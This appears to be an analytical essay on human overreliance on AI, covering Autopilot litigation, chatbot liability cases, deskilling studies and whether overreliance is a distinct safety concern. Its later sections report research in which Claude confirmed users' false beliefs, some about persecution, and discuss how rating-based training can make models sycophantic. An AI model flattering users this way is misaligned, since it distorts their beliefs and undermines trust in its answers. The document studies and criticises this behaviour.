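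These figures don't show that Autopilot caused more crashes than it prevented. Drivers without Autopilot also hit things they could have seen, and NHTSA could not establish a reliable crash rate because Tesla mostly receives data on crashes that set off devices such as airbags. NHTSA relied instead on how avoidable the crashes were. It could therefore find a safety defect in how a product manages its user's attention without first working out whether the product does more harm than good.

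Tesla recalled about two million vehicles in December 2023, saying that Autopilot's controls "may be insufficient to prevent driver misuse", and offered a software update to improve them. By January 2026, nearly 99% of the vehicles had received the update, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026), but that figure doesn't show whether drivers watch the road more. NHTSA opened a new inquiry in 2024 because of crashes after the update and its own preliminary tests (*Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness*, 2024). Part of the remedy was optional and easy for drivers to reverse, and those who trust Autopilot most may be the least likely to keep a feature that repeatedly reminds them to pay attention.

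A jury considered the same problem in *Benavides v. Tesla*. In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 mph and struck a parked SUV. Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, were standing beside the SUV. The crash killed her and badly injured him.

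According to Quimbee's summary of *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc*, the plaintiffs alleged three design defects in Autopilot. First, it switched off if a driver's hands left the wheel for too long, but the driver could restart it at once by shifting into park and back into drive. Second, it worked on any road with lane markings, although Tesla had designed it for motorways. Third, it neither warned the driver, McGee, nor braked. Tesla blamed McGee, who had overridden the car's speed control by pressing the accelerator.

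McGee admitted that he had not driven safely, but Judge Beth Bloom refused to treat him as automatically the only one responsible, partly because he had testified that he expected Autopilot to avoid the collision (Stempel, 2025). His overreliance counted as evidence against the manufacturer as well as against him. Bloom also allowed the claim that Tesla had failed to warn drivers, in part because drivers might have trouble finding the risks in a manual on the car's touchscreen.

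In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33% responsible and ordered it to pay about $243 million, including $200 million in punitive damages. Judge Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). Tesla appealed, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026) lists the case as pending. In July 2026 the Chamber, a business lobby, asked the appeals court to throw out the verdict, arguing that it would oblige manufacturers to adopt safety features that are not standard in the industry. If the court agrees, overreliance cases will be harder to win against a company whose competitors are equally lax.

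The two victims were bystanders who had not relied on anything. A driver who sued over his own injuries would have a weaker case, and most people harmed by a chatbot's answer are like that driver because they relied on it themselves.

### Is a chatbot's answer a product?

The EU's new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), settles whether software is a product by defining it as one. The directive applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. This date was 9 December in the original text and still is in some guides. Older products stay under the previous rules unless a later substantial modification brings them under the new ones (Product Law Perspective, 2026).

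That exception may matter for chatbots, which companies update constantly. Where product-safety rules set no threshold of their own, a modification is substantial only if the manufacturer's first risk assessment did not foresee it and it creates a new hazard, changes the nature of the hazard or increases the risk. A new model that makes fewer errors might not count as a substantial modification, even if users check its output so much less that they miss more errors than before.

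A product is defective under the directive if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect. Courts must consider how the company presents it, its reasonably foreseeable use and the needs of its intended users. A blind user of the label app could argue that an app for blind people shouldn't depend on somebody looking at the box. The company can't exclude its liability to her by contract. Her failure to check could support her claim if it was reasonably foreseeable, but a court may also reduce or refuse her compensation if it finds that the failure was her fault and contributed to the harm.

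Claimants normally have to prove that a product was defective. A court will presume the defect if the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of damage the claimant suffered, unless the company shows otherwise. Once Article 14 applies, a provider that ignores automation bias could face this presumption.

It is less clear whether the directive covers bad advice. Its preamble says that information is not a product. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice decided a case about a column in an Austrian newspaper, *Krone*, which told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours when it should have said minutes. A reader followed the advice and had a skin reaction. The court held that the wrong tip did not make the newspaper a defective product. A chatbot would be a product, but if it gave the same tip, the company could argue that only the information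 caused the harm.

American courts have made a similar distinction. In *Winter v. G. P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people who had relied on an encyclopedia of mushrooms ate poisonous ones and needed liver transplants. A federal appeals court ruled that the ideas in a book are not a product. It distinguished the book from aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products because pilots use them as technical tools. A chatbot that identifies a mushroom from a photo resembles both, since it conveys ideas as a book does and people can use it as a technical tool.

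In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims go ahead in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a case about a 14-year-old boy who killed himself after long conversations with a chatbot. The judge treated the app as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas or expressions in it. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed her reasoning. The case was about emotional dependence, but by the same logic, someone who relied on a wrong answer might have a stronger claim against the design, such as an interface that presents doubtful and certain answers alike, than against the answer itself.

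### Moffatt v. Air Canada

A court can sometimes resolve a dispute over a chatbot's answer without deciding what a chatbot is. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It answered that customers could apply for the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue date. Moffatt bought full-price tickets and applied afterwards. Air Canada refused because its actual policy did not allow claims for completed travel.

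Air Canada argued that Moffatt could have read the correct policy on a page linked in the chatbot's answer. It also argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims, rejected both arguments in February 2024. The tribunal saw no reason why a customer should know that one part of a company's website is accurate and another is not. It found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

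The tribunal's view fits experiments in which most people who saw a chatbot's answer with links never clicked one. But the decision doesn't bind other courts, and it rests on negligent misrepresentation, not product liability. Air Canada was speaking to a customer about its own fares, so the customer could reasonably believe the answer, and the error was easy to prove. The maker of a general assistant that gave the same wrong answer would have no such relationship with the traveller, and would point to the warning under the chat window.

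Such warnings can protect companies. In *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), a Georgia court rejected a defamation claim over a false statement by ChatGPT, partly because ChatGPT had displayed warnings about errors and the journalist who received the statement had not believed it. Courts may also hold the user responsible. In *Mata v. Avianca*, the judge fined the lawyers who had filed invented cases.

### What the rules leave out

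General-purpose assistants fall outside many of these rules because the rules depend on what a product is intended for. Under the AI Act, a chatbot does not become a high-risk system just because a jobseeker asks it for career advice. An employer who adapts it to rank applicants may take on the provider's duties, but the jobseeker gets little more than a notice that she is talking to an AI. The FDA says software that gives patients medical recommendations is a device, but this also depends on intended use, and a company can say its assistant is not meant for diagnosis.

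The AI Act has separate duties for the most capable general-purpose models. The EU's voluntary code of practice on these duties names four risks that companies must always assess: loss of control; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Companies must also look for other serious risks. They could include overreliance among these, but the code doesn't require them to.

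Whether liability law covers a case depends on the kind of harm as well as the kind of product. The Product Liability Directive covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to private property or data. The table shows how this applies to five imaginary people.

| Harm | Rules that may help | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| A blind man takes a wrong dose that a label app read out | EU product liability, medical-device rules | He has to prove a defect, and he may share the blame |
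| A recruiter accepts an AI's wrong ranking and rejects a good applicant | Article 14, from December 2027 | Lost pay alone is not damage under the directive |
| A saver loses money on a share that a chatbot recommended | Negligence, consumer or financial law | Purely financial loss, and a warning on the screen |
| A traveller loses an afternoon to wrong opening hours | Hardly any | The loss is too small to sue over |
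| A radiologist loses skill after years of accepting an AI's readings | Workplace and professional rules | No single error, no date and no recognised injury |

If an assistant has 100 million users and each loses ten minutes a month by acting on wrong answers, together they lose almost 17 million hours a month. No single user has a claim worth bringing, and most will never connect the lost time with the assistant. A regulator could act on the total, as NHTSA did with Autopilot, but NHTSA had crash reports and vehicle data, and nobody collects comparable records of bad advice.

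Gradual harm is even harder to prove in court, because a claim needs a defect, an injury and a link between them. The radiologist's loss of skill might come from the AI, from her age or from a hospital that stopped giving her difficult cases. Each AI reading she accepted may also have been correct, in which case the product would pass a safety rule based on counting errors. Companies and hospitals could test for lost skill by having radiologists read some scans without AI every year, but none of the AI rules described here specifically requires it.

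## Is overreliance a distinct safety concern?

Overreliance isn't necessarily a distinct problem just because the law doesn't fully cover it. Regulators could close many of the legal gaps by extending ordinary product tests to general-purpose assistants. Whether overreliance deserves its own place in AI safety depends on what "distinct" means. It could mean that overreliance has a cause apart from the model's errors, that it needs its own measurement because accuracy tests don't reveal it, or that it needs its own remedy or someone specifically responsible for it.

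A hazard can have its own cause and need its own method of detection without being managed separately. Drowsy driving, for example, has its own cause and can't be detected with a breathalyser, but road-safety agencies deal with it alongside speeding and bad brakes.

### Does it have its own cause?

A wrong answer usually does no harm until somebody acts on it. An app that reads labels aloud is safer for someone who can also read the box than for someone who can't, even if it makes the same errors for both. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI safety in general is not a property of a model, because it depends on how and where people use the model.

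One objection to treating overreliance as a distinct safety concern is that following a better judge is rational. The physicians who used CORA would have answered more questions correctly if they had always followed it. When such a user accepts a wrong answer, the model's error often explains the whole accident. The objection doesn't apply to lawyers who could have looked up a case, or to readers who trust an answer more because it is long. Deference can also be sensible for the user but bad for somebody else, such as a patient who receives a translation that the doctor didn't check.

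Chatbots may also encourage overreliance in a way autopilots didn't, because companies train them partly on people's ratings of their answers. Ibrahim and colleagues cite research suggesting that raters often prefer confident answers regardless of accuracy, and that training on ratings can make models more sycophantic. Competition could make this worse, since users may leave a chatbot that hedges and disagrees for one that doesn't.

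*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study led by Anthropic researchers, looked for this pattern in real conversations with Claude. It defines people as disempowered to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgments aren't authentically their own, or their actions don't fit their values. In a sample of more than 500,000 user-rated conversations, those with a moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received a larger share of positive ratings than average. The share was also above average when users seemed to have adopted false beliefs, but well below average when users had acted against their own values, probably because many of them said they regretted it.

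People can't mark down an error they still believe, but developers don't have to train directly on raw ratings. Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model, which scores answers during training. This one had been trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They gave Claude 360 artificial prompts designed to invite disempowering answers, then used the preference model to select the best of up to 32 answers to each. This selection barely changed the share of disempowering answers. Training with such a model might therefore fail to remove the behaviour, but this test gives little reason to think training would make it much worse.

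Another difference is that one model can give the same wrong answer to millions of people. If two doctors both accept the same model's wrong answer, the second opinion no longer protects the patient. Ibrahim and colleagues warn of similar failures among institutions that use the same system, such as a market crash after many trading programs misread the same news. But a shared error is easier to correct than mistakes a thousand doctors make for different reasons, because a developer who learns of it can fix it for everyone.

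The model's errors don't fully explain overreliance, so in that sense it has its own cause. But most of that cause is familiar from cockpits and factories, where automated systems are also usually right and take effort to check. Training models on people's approval is newer, though the evidence that it increases overreliance is only suggestive.

Overreliance may also reinforce itself. If people who rely on AI lose the skill they need to check it, they will miss more errors and have to rely on it even more.

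### Do doctors lose skill when they use AI?

The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres, each of whom had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In late 2021 the centres introduced an AI system that marks possible growths on the screen, and used it on some days but not others.

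The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the system arrived and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of the 795 earlier colonoscopies and 22.4% of the 648 later ones. Adjusted for patients' age and sex, the odds of finding one were 31% lower in the later period.

This fall is large enough to matter to patients, but the centres' work changed at the same time. Poland suspended its national screening programme in January 2022, so the centres had room for more patients from their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies in the study, including those with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. The doctors may have been more hurried, or the new patients may have had fewer adenomas to find. Zhou (2025) points out in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* that Budzyń and colleagues had no record of how long doctors spent looking, which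 could strongly affect how much they found.

On the days with AI, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of colonoscopies, which is also lower than before the system arrived, though the difference was not statistically significant after adjustment. AI normally improves detection. Zhou cites a review of 44 randomised trials in which it raised the detection rate from 36.7% to 44.7%. If it helped the Polish doctors too, something else must have lowered detection in the later months. That could have been a loss of skill or attention, but a heavier workload or a different mix of patients would explain it just as well.

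Some other results are also less alarming. The average number of advanced adenomas, which are more dangerous, hardly changed. Detection fell most at the two centres where it had been highest, as one would expect if their earlier rates had been high partly by chance. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, cautions against concluding that AI alone caused the fall. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* found no other study with direct evidence that doctors had lost skill through using AI.

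A later trial in Norway found no such loss. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after their use of AI. The table shows how often the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
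| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group's rate after AI differed significantly from its rate before. For the experienced doctors, the data are compatible with a change in the odds of finding a polyp from a 24% fall to a 12% rise, so the trial can't rule out a modest loss. The inexperienced doctors' results are harder to interpret. On average, about 17 months passed between their first and last phases, so improvement from ordinary practice could have hidden a loss of skill. Three of them also performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase.

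Both studies could be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped, and Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may fade once doctors stop using AI. Doctors with almost 28 years' experience on average are unlikely to lose the ability to recognize an adenoma within three months. If AI did cause the decline among the Polish doctors, it probably changed how carefully they looked. A hospital would then need to worry mainly about days when the system is down.

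Neither study tested whether doctors got worse at noticing the AI's mistakes. That skill matters most for overreliance, and a doctor could lose it while still finding adenomas well without the AI.

### Does GPS weaken spatial memory?

Drivers have used GPS for much longer than doctors have used AI, so any lasting effect should be easier to see. In *Habitual use of GPS negatively impacts spatial memory during self-guided navigation*, Dahmani and Bohbot (2020) estimated how many hours 50 regular drivers in Montreal had used GPS in their lives, then tested them in two virtual mazes surrounded by landmarks.

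In one maze, participants saw six pairs of paths and learned which path in each pair led to an object. The researchers then regrouped the paths into new pairs. Someone who had learned that an object lay slightly to the right of the pyramids could still find it, but someone who had only learned to go left on seeing the pyramids, a habit that resembles following turn-by-turn directions, would tend to choose the wrong path.

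Drivers with more GPS experience did worse on five of 11 measures, including the first test with regrouped paths and a map they drew of the other maze. These correlations were weak, between −0.20 and −0.26, so GPS experience accounted for at most about 7% of the variation between drivers on any of the five.

Thirteen of the drivers came back about three years later. Those who had used GPS more in the meantime had declined more on three of the 11 measures. The strongest correlation was −0.68, but with so few people the plausible range was −0.91 to −0.10. The researchers had not originally planned this follow-up, and most of the original drivers did not return.

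People with poor spatial memory might use GPS more. Dahmani and Bohbot argue against this because drivers' GPS use was unrelated to how they rated their own sense of direction. But those ratings predicted ability poorly in the same study. They didn't predict any result in one maze, and in the other, people who rated themselves highly learned the paths faster but did worse once the paths were regrouped. A driver could therefore have used GPS a lot because of poor spatial memory and still have rated her sense of direction as good.

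Topete, He and colleagues (2024), in *How is GPS used?*, found that people who felt more dependent on GPS were worse at learning the layout of a virtual environment, but the researchers could not tell whether the dependence or the poorer learning came first. Participants also said they used GPS less in familiar places, and mostly to check journey times and traffic. That use is sensible, because even drivers who remember the roads perfectly can't know from memory that there has just been a crash.

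A real decline in spatial memory might still do little harm. Sharma and colleagues don't consider someone disempowered if she can no longer navigate by the stars but now has GPS. Drivers protect themselves from bad directions by noticing that the road has turned into a muddy track, an ability that a virtual maze doesn't test.

### Does AI stop people from learning?

Researchers can study cause and effect more easily when people are learning something new, because they can randomly assign who gets AI. The results so far conflict. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes a trial by Shen and Tamkin in which software engineers who used AI while learning a new programming library scored 17% lower on a later quiz. It also describes a 211-person trial by Contractor and Reyes in which access to an assistant raised scores on a later test, taken without it, by 0.27 standard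 deviations. That would move an average person from the 50th percentile to about the 61st, and most of the gain remained a week later.

How people use AI may explain part of the difference. In Contractor and Reyes's trial, people who asked the assistant to explain concepts gained most, while those who had it generate text lost their gains when they had to work alone. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) reports a similar pattern with logic puzzles. People asked for AI help more often when it cost them less, and those who asked for it did worse afterwards without it. But people chose how to use the AI in both experiments, so those who were already struggling may have relied on it more.

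There is reasonable evidence that letting AI do the thinking can stop people from acquiring a skill. The evidence that AI erodes skills experts already have is much weaker, and nobody has shown the full loop in which people rely on AI, become worse at checking it and then rely on it more.

### Does it need its own measurement?

Overreliance is a distinct safety concern. The strongest argument for treating it as one is that testing a model alone can't show how many of its errors users will miss.

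Measuring overreliance is especially important for safety plans that depend on human oversight. Suppose an AI agent attempts a harmful action once in 10,000 tasks, and its developer assumes that human reviewers will stop 95% of these attempts. The developer would expect five harmful actions per million tasks. If tired reviewers stop only half, there will be 50. The developer would have underestimated the number of harmful actions by a factor of ten despite measuring the agent's behaviour perfectly. Even people who care only about the most serious risks from AI therefore have a reason to measure overreliance.

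Tests of factual accuracy can also miss harm that develops during a conversation. Sharma and colleagues used AI models to classify 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. About 0.076% had a severe potential to distort the user's view of reality. At that rate, a chatbot with 100 million daily conversations would have 76,000 such conversations a day. Among conversations with at least a moderate potential, the most common problem was that Claude agreed with what the user already believed, while outright fabrication was rare. Some users repeatedly asked whether other people were persecuting them, and Claude treated everyday events as proof.

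These figures don't measure how common overreliance is. The researchers saw only single conversations, so they usually couldn't tell what users did afterwards, and they warn that their classifiers make mistakes. They also treat reliance as a factor that may make disempowerment more likely, not as disempowerment itself. But their results help show which topics to look at more closely. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had a moderate or severe potential for disempowerment, compared with less than 1% of those about software development.

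Critics can fairly reply that car makers and usability researchers already measure how people respond to a system's failures. Testing for overreliance is different from testing for accuracy, but it does not require a new science. Tests for overreliance are not routine for general-purpose chatbots.

Another criticism is that laboratory studies with deliberately wrong advice can't show how often people come to harm. Ibrahim and colleagues blame the shortage of evidence partly on poor measures, and respond that waiting for more evidence would be dangerous when harms such as lost skills build up slowly. This is a good argument for measuring overreliance now, but a weaker one for costly safeguards, because a lack of measurements is not evidence that the harm is large.

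### Will better models end the problem?

People will rarely accept a mistake if models rarely make one, but Ibrahim and colleagues argue that the mistakes of more capable models are harder to detect because their output is more convincing. They add that people will still have to oversee these systems, or at least should, for legal and social reasons.

The point about convincing errors is only partly persuasive, since a large enough gain in accuracy reduces undetected errors even if users stop catching any. The point about oversight is stronger. If a system errs once in 10,000 cases, an official who must approve all its decisions and handles 20 cases a day will see an error about once every two years, and it will probably look much like the correct decisions around it. Her approval could easily become a formality. A government might accept that for parking permits, but it should not count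 her approval as a safeguard when the system decides who loses a disability benefit.

Better models also make underreliance more harmful. In the 44 trials Zhou cites, AI helped doctors find an adenoma in about eight more patients out of every 100. A doctor who ignored the AI would leave those growths in place. A safety team should therefore also treat rejected good advice as a safety problem when the advice concerns something as serious as cancer.

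### Does it need its own remedy, and whose job is it?

Most of the remedies are ordinary good design, such as making answers easier to check and stopping a dangerous action before it takes effect. Changing how developers use ratings in training is more specific to chatbots, but they already do this to reduce sycophancy.

Remedies for overreliance that slow people down can be paternalistic. An adult who wants a quick answer about a film doesn't need a chatbot that first asks what she thinks. Designers can often avoid being paternalistic by making answers easier to check instead of requiring people to check them. They have a better reason to require a check when a mistake would harm someone else.

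AI companies say they want to respect users' choices about how much to rely on AI. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which describes the values and behaviour Anthropic wants from Claude, accepts reliance that a person would endorse on reflection. For example, someone who just needs a working program may be happy never to learn how to write one, while a student may not be. OpenAI lists human agency among the values in its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave.

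Asking whether users endorse their reliance is a sensible test for lost skills, since people can decide which skills they want to keep. It works less well for false beliefs. Sharma and colleagues report that most users who acted on beliefs Claude had wrongly confirmed showed no regret, so they would presumably have endorsed their reliance if asked. A company that takes the principle seriously has to find out whether users would still endorse their reliance once they knew the answer was wrong.

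The *International AI Safety Report 2026* discusses automation bias as part of a wider risk to human autonomy. Counting errors would miss part of this risk, because people can hand over too many of their decisions even to a system that is always right. But heavy reliance can also increase autonomy. For example, a blind woman who uses an app to read her post no longer has to show it to a neighbour.

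Responsibility for overreliance is a harder problem than design. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the companies that develop and deploy AI should be mainly responsible for preventing accidents, and that market forces will often give them enough reason to do so, with regulation filling the gaps. Overreliance is likely to be one of those gaps, because a customer who never notices a wrong answer won't complain or leave over it, and may even give it a good rating.

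When several organisations are involved, there may also be no one responsible for overreliance. A developer decides how confident its model sounds, and a hospital decides how many minutes a doctor has to read each note. The doctor makes the last check but controls neither of these. All three can do their parts reasonably well without anyone knowing how many errors reach patients. Overreliance therefore needs someone whose job is to measure that number and act on it, more than it needs a separate remedy. The hospital should do this for its own system, with data from the developer, and a company should do it for any chatbot it offers directly to the public.

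Not every AI mistake that people accept should go to a safety team, though. If wrong opening hours counted as a safety incident, the team would have less time for wrong medication doses, and "safety" would soon mean little more than "quality". A reasonable boundary would include mistakes that can cause serious or irreversible harm and those that weaken a safeguard other people depend on. By that standard, a reviewer who approves an agent's actions without reading them is a safety problem even if nothing has gone wrong yet. The product team can handle other legitimate complaints, such as one from a tourist who was given the wrong hours for a museum.
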